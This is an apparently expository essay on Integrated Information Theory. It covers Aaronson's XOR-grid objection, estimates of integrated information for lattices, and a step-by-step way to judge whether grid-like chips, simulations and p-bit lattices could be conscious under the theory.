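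Adam McKenty, a reader of Aaronson's blog, pointed out a weakness in the thermometer analogy. People can feel the heat of many things, but each person can feel only their own consciousness. Someone who had felt heat only in an electric kettle might conclude that a frying pan can't get hot because it has no cord. This is a good reason not to treat "a grid isn't conscious" as an observation. Aaronson himself notes in *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness* (2019) that there is no independent consciousness-meter for calibrating a theory's predictions.

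In *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, Albantakis (2025) argues that any complete theory will imply that some very simple system is conscious. She considers it unscientific to require a minimum size or complexity only to avoid an uncomfortable result. Her argument answers the objection that simple systems can't be conscious at all, but not Aaronson's objection that a grid could be more conscious than a person.

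Intuition can still affect how much evidence a theory needs. Aaronson says he could accept another odd implication of IIT, that only one of two systems that behave the same way might be conscious, if the theory's successes elsewhere forced him to. Albantakis thinks theories can be validated only through the experience of healthy adults who can report it. They therefore agree on where the supporting evidence would have to come from, but experiments on felt space have so far supplied little of it.

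Aaronson also accused Tononi of a double standard for relying on common opinion about the cerebellum while dismissing it about the grid. For all anyone knows, he said, the cerebellum has a consciousness of its own. Another reader replied that people without a cerebellum provide direct evidence about the consciousness they can report. That is true, and IIT has to explain why that consciousness doesn't depend on the cerebellum. The cerebellum's wiring offers an explanation. But the evidence doesn't show that the cerebellum feels nothing, and there is no comparable evidence about a grid.

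### Whether a lattice is a complex under IIT 4.0

The quantity Aaronson called Φ is closest to what IIT 4.0 calls φ_s, because he calculated it by looking for the weakest split of a whole system. In IIT 4.0, φ_s determines whether a system is a complex. Nobody appears to have published φ_s for a large XOR grid, but the formulas allow an estimate.

If noise replaces any input to an XOR gate, the gate becomes equally likely to be ON or OFF. Each gate that receives input across a cut therefore loses one ibit. A cut across the middle of a square grid of n gates affects √n of them. The cut with the smallest loss may run elsewhere, but its loss also grows as √n. In a long line, the loss is about 2 ibits regardless of length. A stretch of four gates can also reach 2 ibits, so a longer line has no advantage over its parts. On the effect side, then, the growth rates for the grid and the line still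 hold if the gates never make errors.

The cause side can greatly change the result. *System Integrated Information* explains that degeneracy, where several earlier states lead to the same current state, lowers φ_s. In a 10 × 10 grid whose gates take input only from their neighbours, every state that can arise has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible predecessors, which reduces φ_s from roughly 10 ibits to roughly 0.01. In a 10 × 11 grid every state has exactly one predecessor, so φ_s is not reduced. Aaronson's matrix with doubled rows is an extreme case of degeneracy, because each state it can reach has p^(n/2) predecessors. His original Vandermonde matrix is reversible and so has no degeneracy.

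Errors matter even more because the formula for φ_s multiplies the logarithm by the probability of the whole effect. If each of n gates works correctly with probability q, that probability is qⁿ. The table gives rough values in ibits for grids with slightly unequal sides, first with perfect gates and then with gates that err once in 10,000 steps. The exact position of the cut could change the √n estimates by a factor of about two.

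| Number of gates | Perfect gates, IIT 4.0 | With errors, IIT 4.0 | With errors, 2025 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 100 | 10 | 9.9 | 0.014 |
| About 10,000 | 100 | 37 | 1.4 |
| About 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 4 × 10⁻⁴¹ |

At a fixed error rate, φ_s rises with size and then collapses, so patches of a very large grid have a higher φ_s than the whole. Perfect gates don't solve this, because a grid of them has a φ_s of zero under the 2025 revision by Mayner and colleagues. Even with the best error rate for each size, φ_s would reach only about 7 ibits for a million gates and 16 for a trillion. It has no upper limit in principle, but it grows far more slowly than √n. The same penalty applies to the brain's billions of unreliable neurons, so it gives the brain no advantage over the grid. For either system, φ_s might be higher at a coarser grain.

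The all-OFF line in *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?* is much less integrated than an XOR grid. Under the original IIT 4.0 formulas, cutting the line in the middle loses at most about 0.006 ibits, while a single interior unit has a φ_s of about 0.6. The line would therefore break up into single units, like the eye-turning grid of Grasso and colleagues.

Published results on lattices are more encouraging for IIT, but they concern a different kind of lattice. Albantakis and colleagues found that their six-unit lattice with varied connections is a complex. They also mention, but don't show, preliminary work in which lattices of specialised units were well suited to forming large complexes. Those units have different input-output functions and share some of their inputs and outputs, whereas the gates in Tononi's grid all do the same thing.

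Pruss (2024), in *Integrated Information Theory doesn't seem to get integrated information right*, suggests that the counterexamples may instead show that Φ measures integration badly. That would leave open whether consciousness is integration measured properly. The difference between the 10 × 10 and 10 × 11 grids somewhat supports this, since it is hard to believe that one extra row makes a grid a thousand times more integrated.

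### What a conscious lattice would experience

Aaronson asked why, if staring at a wall is evidence that a grid is conscious, staring at a rope isn't evidence that a line is. A rope also has points in order, with some between others. The later derivation strengthens this question, because in it a line of eight units has the structure of extended space. IIT's answer is that a line can have the right kind of structure without being integrated enough to be a complex. But then looking at a wall can't show that a grid is a complex either, and at most suggests what a grid would experience if it were one.

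In his 2014 reply to Aaronson, Tononi asserted that a grid's causes and effects match the relations within felt space. Haun and Tononi calculated those causes and effects in 2019 and found the match. The calculation could have shown no match, as it did for their scrambled network. But inferring from the match that a grid has an experience still depends on the identity between experience and structure, which Aaronson disputes. He could accept every distinction and relation in the calculation and still hold that a grid contributes to felt space only as part of a working brain.

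The calculation also doesn't transfer directly to XOR gates. In Haun and Tononi's grid, a single unit has an effect on itself. In an XOR grid, a single gate has no effect that IIT would count, because with noise in a neighbour's other inputs, that neighbour is equally likely to be ON or OFF whatever the gate's state. To have an effect, a mechanism must include every input to at least one gate, so single gates and two-by-two patches away from the edges specify no distinctions, although they would be among the smallest spots in a grid-like space. The larger distinctions might still connect, fuse and include each other, but nobody appears to have checked. No published calculation appears to show a single lattice that is both a complex and an extension.

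Pautz (2015), in *What is Integrated Information Theory a Theory Of?*, asks what it would mean for a grid with an enormous Φ to have ten times a person's "amount" of consciousness. Barrett and colleagues answer that a high Φ shouldn't count as more consciousness. They propose describing a system's consciousness by several quantities, including its average Φ over time, how much its structure varies and how complex that structure is. An inactive grid would score high only on average Φ, since it would experience nothing but an empty, unchanging expanse. This makes it less absurd that the grid has a higher Φ than a person, but it departs from IIT 4.0, which identifies Φ with the quantity of consciousness.

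Their point about change also applies only to inactive grids. If one gate in a 10 × 11 XOR grid is ON, its neighbours turn ON at the next step, and the pattern never stops changing.

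## Judging whether a grid-like chip meets the conditions

Engineers lay out many chips as grids, including camera sensors, memories and processors that imitate networks of neurons. Like Tononi's grid of XOR gates, such a chip would have an experience under IIT only if its units formed a complex or belonged to one. The experience would feel extended or flowing only if the Φ-structure had the matching form. These conditions depend on how the chip's parts affect each other, not on what they are made of. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), an artificial brain made of silicon would be conscious in the same sense as people if it met IIT's postulates and had a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's.

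### A procedure in six steps

1. *Choose the units and the grain.* The units have to be physical parts, such as transistors, logic gates or capacitors, and not variables in a program. Albantakis and colleagues allow units of any size from brain regions down to quarks. For a chip, one could start with storage cells over one clock cycle, then try finer and coarser descriptions to find the highest φ_s.
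2. *Draw the causal graph.* Draw an arrow from X to Y if changing X alone changes the probability of Y's next state. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, point out that the TPM of an artificial system follows from its architecture and update rules, so nobody has to measure it as they would in a brain.
3. *Check the arrows.* Look for units that influence themselves, neighbours that influence each other in both directions, and units with several inputs. If the arrows don't lead from every unit to every other, the set as a whole has a φ_s of zero and needs no further work.
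4. *Find the complex.* Compute φ_s for the grid and for the sets that overlap it, including single units.
5. *Unfold a small patch.* The published grid models have seven or eight units, which is a realistic size for a complete calculation.
6. *Test the patch.* Check for connection, fusion and inclusion, and for whether causes and effects coincide, as in an extension, or lie shifted apart, as in a flow.

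The fourth step is the hardest for a real chip. Marshall and colleagues used the bottlenecks in conventional computers to shorten the calculation, but chips with more distributed wiring need the full search over cuts and subsets. For these chips, Marshall and colleagues propose examining only the most promising cuts, or sampling states and cuts at random and reporting φ_s with a confidence interval. Both methods still have to be developed and checked against small systems for which φ_s can be calculated exactly.

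### Causal neighbours and physical neighbours

A chip's floor plan is a poor guide to its causal graph. Many designers arrange a ring of processors so that each one is linked to those two places away, because a simple row would need one long wire from end to end to close the ring. Processors side by side on such a chip may therefore have no direct link. In memory chips, neighboring rows can influence each other even though no circuit diagram shows a link between them. Reading one row many thousands of times in quick succession can flip bits in the rows next to it, an effect engineers call rowhammer, but the rows influence each other this way only under that unusual pattern of use.

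In IIT, a chip's Φ-structure depends on its causal graph. Marshall and colleagues explain that the theory doesn't take space as a given, and that the units of a complex don't have to be close together. Engineers could move every unit of a chip to a random position without changing its Φ-structure, as long as they kept all the links and delays the same. Rewiring the units in place could change it completely.

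### Why one-way links are not enough

A shift register is a row of storage cells in which each cell copies its neighbour's value at every clock tick. It looks like an obvious candidate for a directed grid because it holds past inputs in order and all its links run in the same direction.

Suppose values move from cell 1 to cell 7, and we divide the register into cells 1–4 and cells 5–7. IIT allows a partition to cut the links in one direction while leaving those in the other intact, which Mayner and colleagues call a directed partition. No link runs from cells 5–7 back to cells 1–4, so a cut in that direction changes no probabilities, and φ_s is zero. The same argument works for any group of cells. A single cell doesn't affect its own next value either, so the register contains no complex at the grain of clock ticks. At a finer grain, each cell typically holds its bit in a small loop of gates,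 which might be a complex by itself.

Albantakis and colleagues found the same effect in a calculation comparing three systems that all count coins in the same way. One system forms a three-unit complex with a Φ of 21.01 ibits. In another, unit A influences B and C but nothing influences A in return, so the system's φ_s is zero and it splits into two smaller complexes.

The directed grid avoids a φ_s of exactly zero because each unit also has a weak link towards the "now". With the published weights, the probability that all seven units keep their states is 0.089. Cutting one weak link in the middle lowers one unit's probability of keeping its state from 0.731 to 0.711, so the loss is

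0.089 × log₂(0.731 / 0.711) ≈ 0.004

A unit such as D has a φ_s of about 0.10 on its own because it links to itself. Under IIT 4.0, the grid would therefore break up into single units if it stood alone. This inference from the published weights doesn't apply if the grid is part of a larger complex, as Comolatti and colleagues assume.

Running a wire from the last cell of a shift register back to the first turns it into a ring, which has a different weakness:

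| System | φ_s of the whole, IIT 4.0 | φ_s of a single unit | Mechanisms of several units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift register | 0 | 0 | None |
| Ring of six noisy units | 1.74 | 0 | None |
| Directed grid of seven | About 0.004 | About 0.10 | 72 |

The ring is a complex, but it has no joint mechanisms, so nothing in it can correspond to a moment longer than an instant. The directed grid has joint mechanisms that could correspond to longer moments, but it isn't integrated enough to form a single complex. To support the feeling of time, a chip would need both joint mechanisms and enough integration.

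### Why a simulated grid does not count

One could program an ordinary computer to simulate a grid instead of building one. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024, last revised March 2025), Findlay, Marshall and colleagues tested whether a simulation has the same causal structure as what it simulates.

The target was a system of four logic gates, P, Q, R and S. The computer had 117 units and could simulate any such system. Four data registers, P′ to S′, held the state of the simulation, and other registers held the target's TPM as a program. A multiplexer, a circuit that selects one of several inputs, used the current state to look up the next one. The result stayed in a buffer until a clock triggered its transfer to the data registers. Each step of the target took the computer eight updates, and the two systems went through the same sequence of states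 indefinitely.

According to Marshall and colleagues, the target was a single complex with many distinctions and relations. The whole computer had a φ_s of zero. Whatever its state, it broke up into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6. The clock helps explain why the whole isn't integrated, though this is an inference. The clock drives the registers, but nothing in the simulation affects it, so cutting the links back to it changes nothing.

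The researchers then programmed the computer to simulate a different target, a cellular automaton following Rule 110. This target was itself a tiny grid, a row of cells in which each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Its Φ-structure was very different from the first target's, but those of the computer's complexes stayed simple and much the same. The computer represented the target's physical links between neighbouring cells only as stored bits. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) calls the computer an aggregate of "dust", because it exists for itself only as many separate fragments.

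Under IIT, one can't recover the grid at a coarser grain by counting eight updates as one step and the data registers as units, even though P′ to S′ would then affect each other just as P to S do. In their 2025 essay, Marshall and colleagues explain that a macro unit, which is a unit made of several smaller ones, must have integrated cause-effect power of its own. The influence of P′ on Q′ runs through the multiplexer, program and clock, which serve all four registers, so one can't simply divide the computer into four integrated units. They report that the computer's structure still didn't match the target's at coarser grains, because the units that IIT allows don't correspond to the simulation's variables and because bottlenecks prevent a complex with a high Φ. A larger computer of the same design could simulate larger systems, but it would break up in the same way.

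Under the later revision of φ_s, the target's φ_s would also be zero at the grain of gates, because both systems consist of deterministic logic gates. The contrast between the two would then disappear. Adding noise to the gates could restore it, and Marshall and colleagues propose to include noise in their next comparisons. IIT's general claim about simulation doesn't depend on this example, but the example is the claim's best-known demonstration and needs a new calculation.

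### The functionalist reply

A functionalist can accept all of these numbers but deny that they settle whether the computer is conscious. If someone changes P′, the other registers change eight updates later in the way that Q, R and S would have changed. This causal fact about the computer doesn't depend on how an observer interprets it. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) cites a related question from Chalmers, who asks why a conventional computer can't be conscious, given that IIT describes causal structures as probabilistic automata and some of these have a Φ above zero. IIT's answer depends heavily on the rule about macro units, and a functionalist sees no independent reason to accept that rule.

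Tononi and Koch compare a simulated brain to a simulated giant star, which doesn't bend space-time around the computer. The comparison works if consciousness is like gravity. But functionalists think consciousness is more like adding, and a simulated calculator does add numbers.

*Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) compares two circuits for an electronic tollbooth, one with feedback and one without. Both go through the same eight internal memory states in response to the same inputs. Under IIT, only the circuit with feedback could be a complex, but no test of the tollbooth's function would reveal the difference. A proponent of IIT can reply that an engineer could find it by testing the wiring, but a physical difference between the circuits doesn't show that one of them feels anything.

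Functionalists also have yet to settle which functions matter. Albantakis notes that a purely functional global workspace, a system that broadcasts information to many specialised processes, could be a giant look-up table. She says functionalists still lack a principled way to decide which input-output functions imply such a workspace.

Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, trace the disagreement to the level of description. They distinguish five levels of functional organisation and place computational theories at the second and IIT, which focuses on intrinsic causal structure, at the third. On this view, both sides care about organisation, but IIT requires a finer match. The level chosen changes how one should assess a chip. A computational functionalist would ignore a grid-like chip's wiring and ask what it can do. By that standard, a simulated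 grid could be part of a conscious system, and a bare lattice probably couldn't be conscious by itself.

### Clocks, shared wires and reliable gates

Most chips use a clock, and their causal graph depends on the length of the time step. Over a small fraction of a clock cycle, most storage cells keep their values, so neighbours seem to have no influence on each other. The influence of the wiring appears over a full cycle. The clock can't belong to the complex if nothing on the chip affects it. Tononi and Koch suspect that a computer's complexes would exist at the very fast timescale of its clock. A one-gigahertz clock ticks 30 million times in 30 milliseconds, the length of one instant in the model of felt time.

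When many units share a bus, a set of wires they use in turn, only one unit sends a signal during each tick, so most pairs of units have no influence on each other in that tick. Over enough ticks for every unit to take a turn, they may all influence each other, but only through the bus. Cutting only the few links at this bottleneck can separate large parts of the chip. Tononi and Koch also point to the low fan-in and fan-out of digital circuits, meaning that each gate has few inputs and drives few others.

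Reliability is a drawback under the 2025 revision. Suppose each gate makes an error once in 10¹⁵ steps. A billion such gates have an intrinsic differentiation of

10⁹ × 10⁻¹⁵ × 1.44 ≈ 0.0000014 ibits

and φ_s can't be higher than this. The limit applies only at the grain of single gates. Mayner and colleagues list three sources of indeterminism for larger units: randomness in the small units, the grouping of many small states into one large state, and fluctuations in the surroundings. A chip with almost perfect gates might therefore still have alternatives available to it at a coarser grain, provided its macro units pass the integration test.

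### How common designs compare

The verdicts below are inferences from how these chips are usually wired. Nobody appears to have published an IIT calculation for any of them.

| Design | Self-influence | Influence between neighbours | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image sensor | Charge stored in each pixel | None intended | Separate pixels |
| Memory array | Loop or charge in each cell | None intended | Separate cells |
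| Systolic array | In some registers | One way | φ_s of zero for the whole |
| Mesh of processor cores | Yes | Both ways, through routers | Breaks up within the cores |
| Analogue resistive grid | Charge stored at each node | Both ways | Open |
| Cellular neural network | Adjustable | Adjustable | Open |
| Lattice of probabilistic bits | Often none | Both ways | Small patches may be complexes |

Image sensors most clearly fail the conditions. In a typical phone camera, each pixel collects charge from the light that falls on it and passes the result to a wire shared by its column. The charge gives a pixel some influence on its own next state, but pixels don't affect each other except through slight leakage, so the sensor resembles the eye-turning map without lateral links. Older CCD sensors pass charge from pixel to pixel, but only in one direction during readout, so they act as shift registers.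 Leakage could let pixels influence each other very weakly, and the φ_s of that influence is unknown.

Each cell in static memory holds its bit in a loop of two inverters, gates that output the opposite of their input. Two perfectly reliable inverters have the same φ_s as the perfect copying pair, which is 2 ibits under IIT 4.0 and zero under the revision. At this grain, a memory with a billion cells is therefore a billion tiny complexes under IIT 4.0 and almost nothing under the revision. In both cases, the cells have no relations with each other. Dynamic memory stores each bit as charge on a capacitor, and its cells are just as separate.

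Systolic arrays look more promising. H. T. Kung and Charles Leiserson introduced them in the late 1970s as grids of simple processors that pass data to their neighbours in a regular rhythm. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, a chip for running neural networks, has 256 × 256 cells that multiply and add. Inputs move across the array and partial sums move down it, while the stored weights stay in place. The links join neighbours, and each cell combines several inputs, so joint mechanisms could exist. But neither the inputs nor the sums travel back, so a one-way cut makes no difference. Results return to the array later through memory and control circuits, which would add a feedback path through a bottleneck. No one has calculated φ_s for the larger system that includes those circuits.

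In a mesh of processor cores, neighbouring routers exchange messages in both directions, so the mesh can pass the test of mutual influence. SpiNNaker, a machine built to simulate networks of neurons, gives each of its chips six neighbours, like the hexagonal grid in the model of space. But its cores are ordinary stored-program processors, and the neurons exist only in software. IBM's TrueNorth has 4,096 cores in a square mesh, and the circuitry in each core updates 256 neurons one after another, which is called time-multiplexing. Intel's first Loihi chip also uses time-multiplexing. The states of two simulated neurons sit in separate memory cells and the same circuit updates both, so the neurons don't influence each other directly, though they may appear to. A longer time step would include the influence of every neuron on its targets, but the neurons would still have to qualify as integrated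 macro units, which seems unlikely.

Some neuromorphic chips, such as the analogue BrainScaleS, give each neuron its own circuit. Marshall and colleagues suggest BrainScaleS as a platform for tests. They see three possible outcomes for a neuromorphic chip that simulates another system: little causal structure, a rich structure unrelated to the simulation, or a rich structure that resembles the simulated system's. The last outcome would mean that a simulation can share the experience of its target if the hardware has the right links. Until someone calculates a chip's causal structure, the fact that it is neuromorphic gives no reason to expect any one of these outcomes.

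The analogue resistive grid comes closest to the published model of space. In the late 1980s, Misha Mahowald and Carver Mead built a silicon retina in which resistors join each node to six neighbours. Current can flow either way through a resistor, so neighbours influence each other symmetrically, and the charge at each node partly determines its own next voltage. Over a very short time step, a change in voltage mainly affects the nearest nodes. Over a step long enough for the network to settle, it also affects distant ones. Two nodes far apart could then form a joint mechanism without the nodes between them, which would violate the condition for connection. The grid might therefore be an extension at a short time step but not at a long one. IIT's formulas are also defined for units with a few distinct states, so someone would first have to divide the continuous voltages into ranges.

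Cellular neural networks, which Leon Chua and Lin Yang proposed in 1988, add control over the links between cells. Each cell has an analogue state that depends on its own output, the outputs of nearby cells and outside inputs. The same small table of weights, called a template, sets the strength of these influences for every cell. A symmetric template makes the chip an undirected grid, and a template with stronger links on one side can make it a directed grid. If the weights between neighbours are zero, the cells don't influence one another, and if influence runs only one way, the chip fails the conditions, as a shift register does. Changing this chip's program can change the physical influence of one cell on another, which isn't true of the computer in Findlay and colleagues' study. The wiring can thus meet the third step of the procedure, but whether any template makes the chip both a complex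 and an extension still has to be calculated.

### What coupled random bits add

A probabilistic bit, or p-bit, is a circuit that switches randomly between ON and OFF, with odds that depend on its inputs. Engineers connect p-bits in lattices to solve optimisation problems. Because p-bits are noisy, they avoid the penalty for determinism, and the links between them are usually equally strong in both directions. But a basic p-bit's next state doesn't depend on its current one, so it has no self-influence.

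For example, suppose four p-bits are arranged in a square, and each turns ON with probability 0.9 if both its neighbours are ON, 0.5 if one is and 0.1 if neither is. All four update together, and all are now ON. By the IIT 4.0 formulas, the square has a φ_s of about 0.55 ibits, and no smaller set has more than 0.35. The 2025 revision gives the same value for the square. The square is therefore a complex, according to this unpublished calculation.

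Its Φ-structure, however, isn't like felt space. If the units are coloured like a chessboard, black units influence only white ones and white units only black ones. A mechanism containing both colours can be split by colour without cutting any links, so it is reducible. This means no two adjacent units can form a joint mechanism. The black units' distinctions have their causes and effects among the white units, and vice versa, so no relation links the two groups. The copying pair A and B was the smallest example of this. The argument applies to any line or square lattice with links only between neighbours, including one made of XOR gates. It doesn't apply to a hexagonal grid with six neighbours per unit, because three units can all be neighbours of each other.

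Many p-bit chips update the black units first and then the white units. This doesn't help at the grain of a full round, because the old states of the black units disappear before they can affect anything. Cutting the black units' outputs therefore makes no difference at that grain, so the φ_s of the whole lattice is zero.

Self-links can repair the structure. Adjacent units form joint mechanisms if each p-bit in the square also takes its own state as an input, as strong as each neighbour, and turns ON with probability 0.92, 0.69, 0.31 or 0.08 when three, two, one or none of its three inputs are ON. With these settings, when all four units are ON and update together, the square has a φ_s of about 0.25 ibits, just above the 0.22 of an adjacent pair and the 0.16 of a single unit. So a small lattice can have self-influence and mutual influence and still be a complex. Four units are too few to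 test for an extension, and larger lattices with the same weights would probably break up, because the probability of the whole effect falls with every added unit.

Quantum annealers have a related design. They use adjustable couplers to link tiny superconducting circuits that behave like magnetic spins. The couplings work in both directions, but the circuits are quantum systems, and Marshall and colleagues describe applying IIT to such systems as initial work. No one appears to have calculated whether a lattice of these circuits would be a complex, or what structure it would have.
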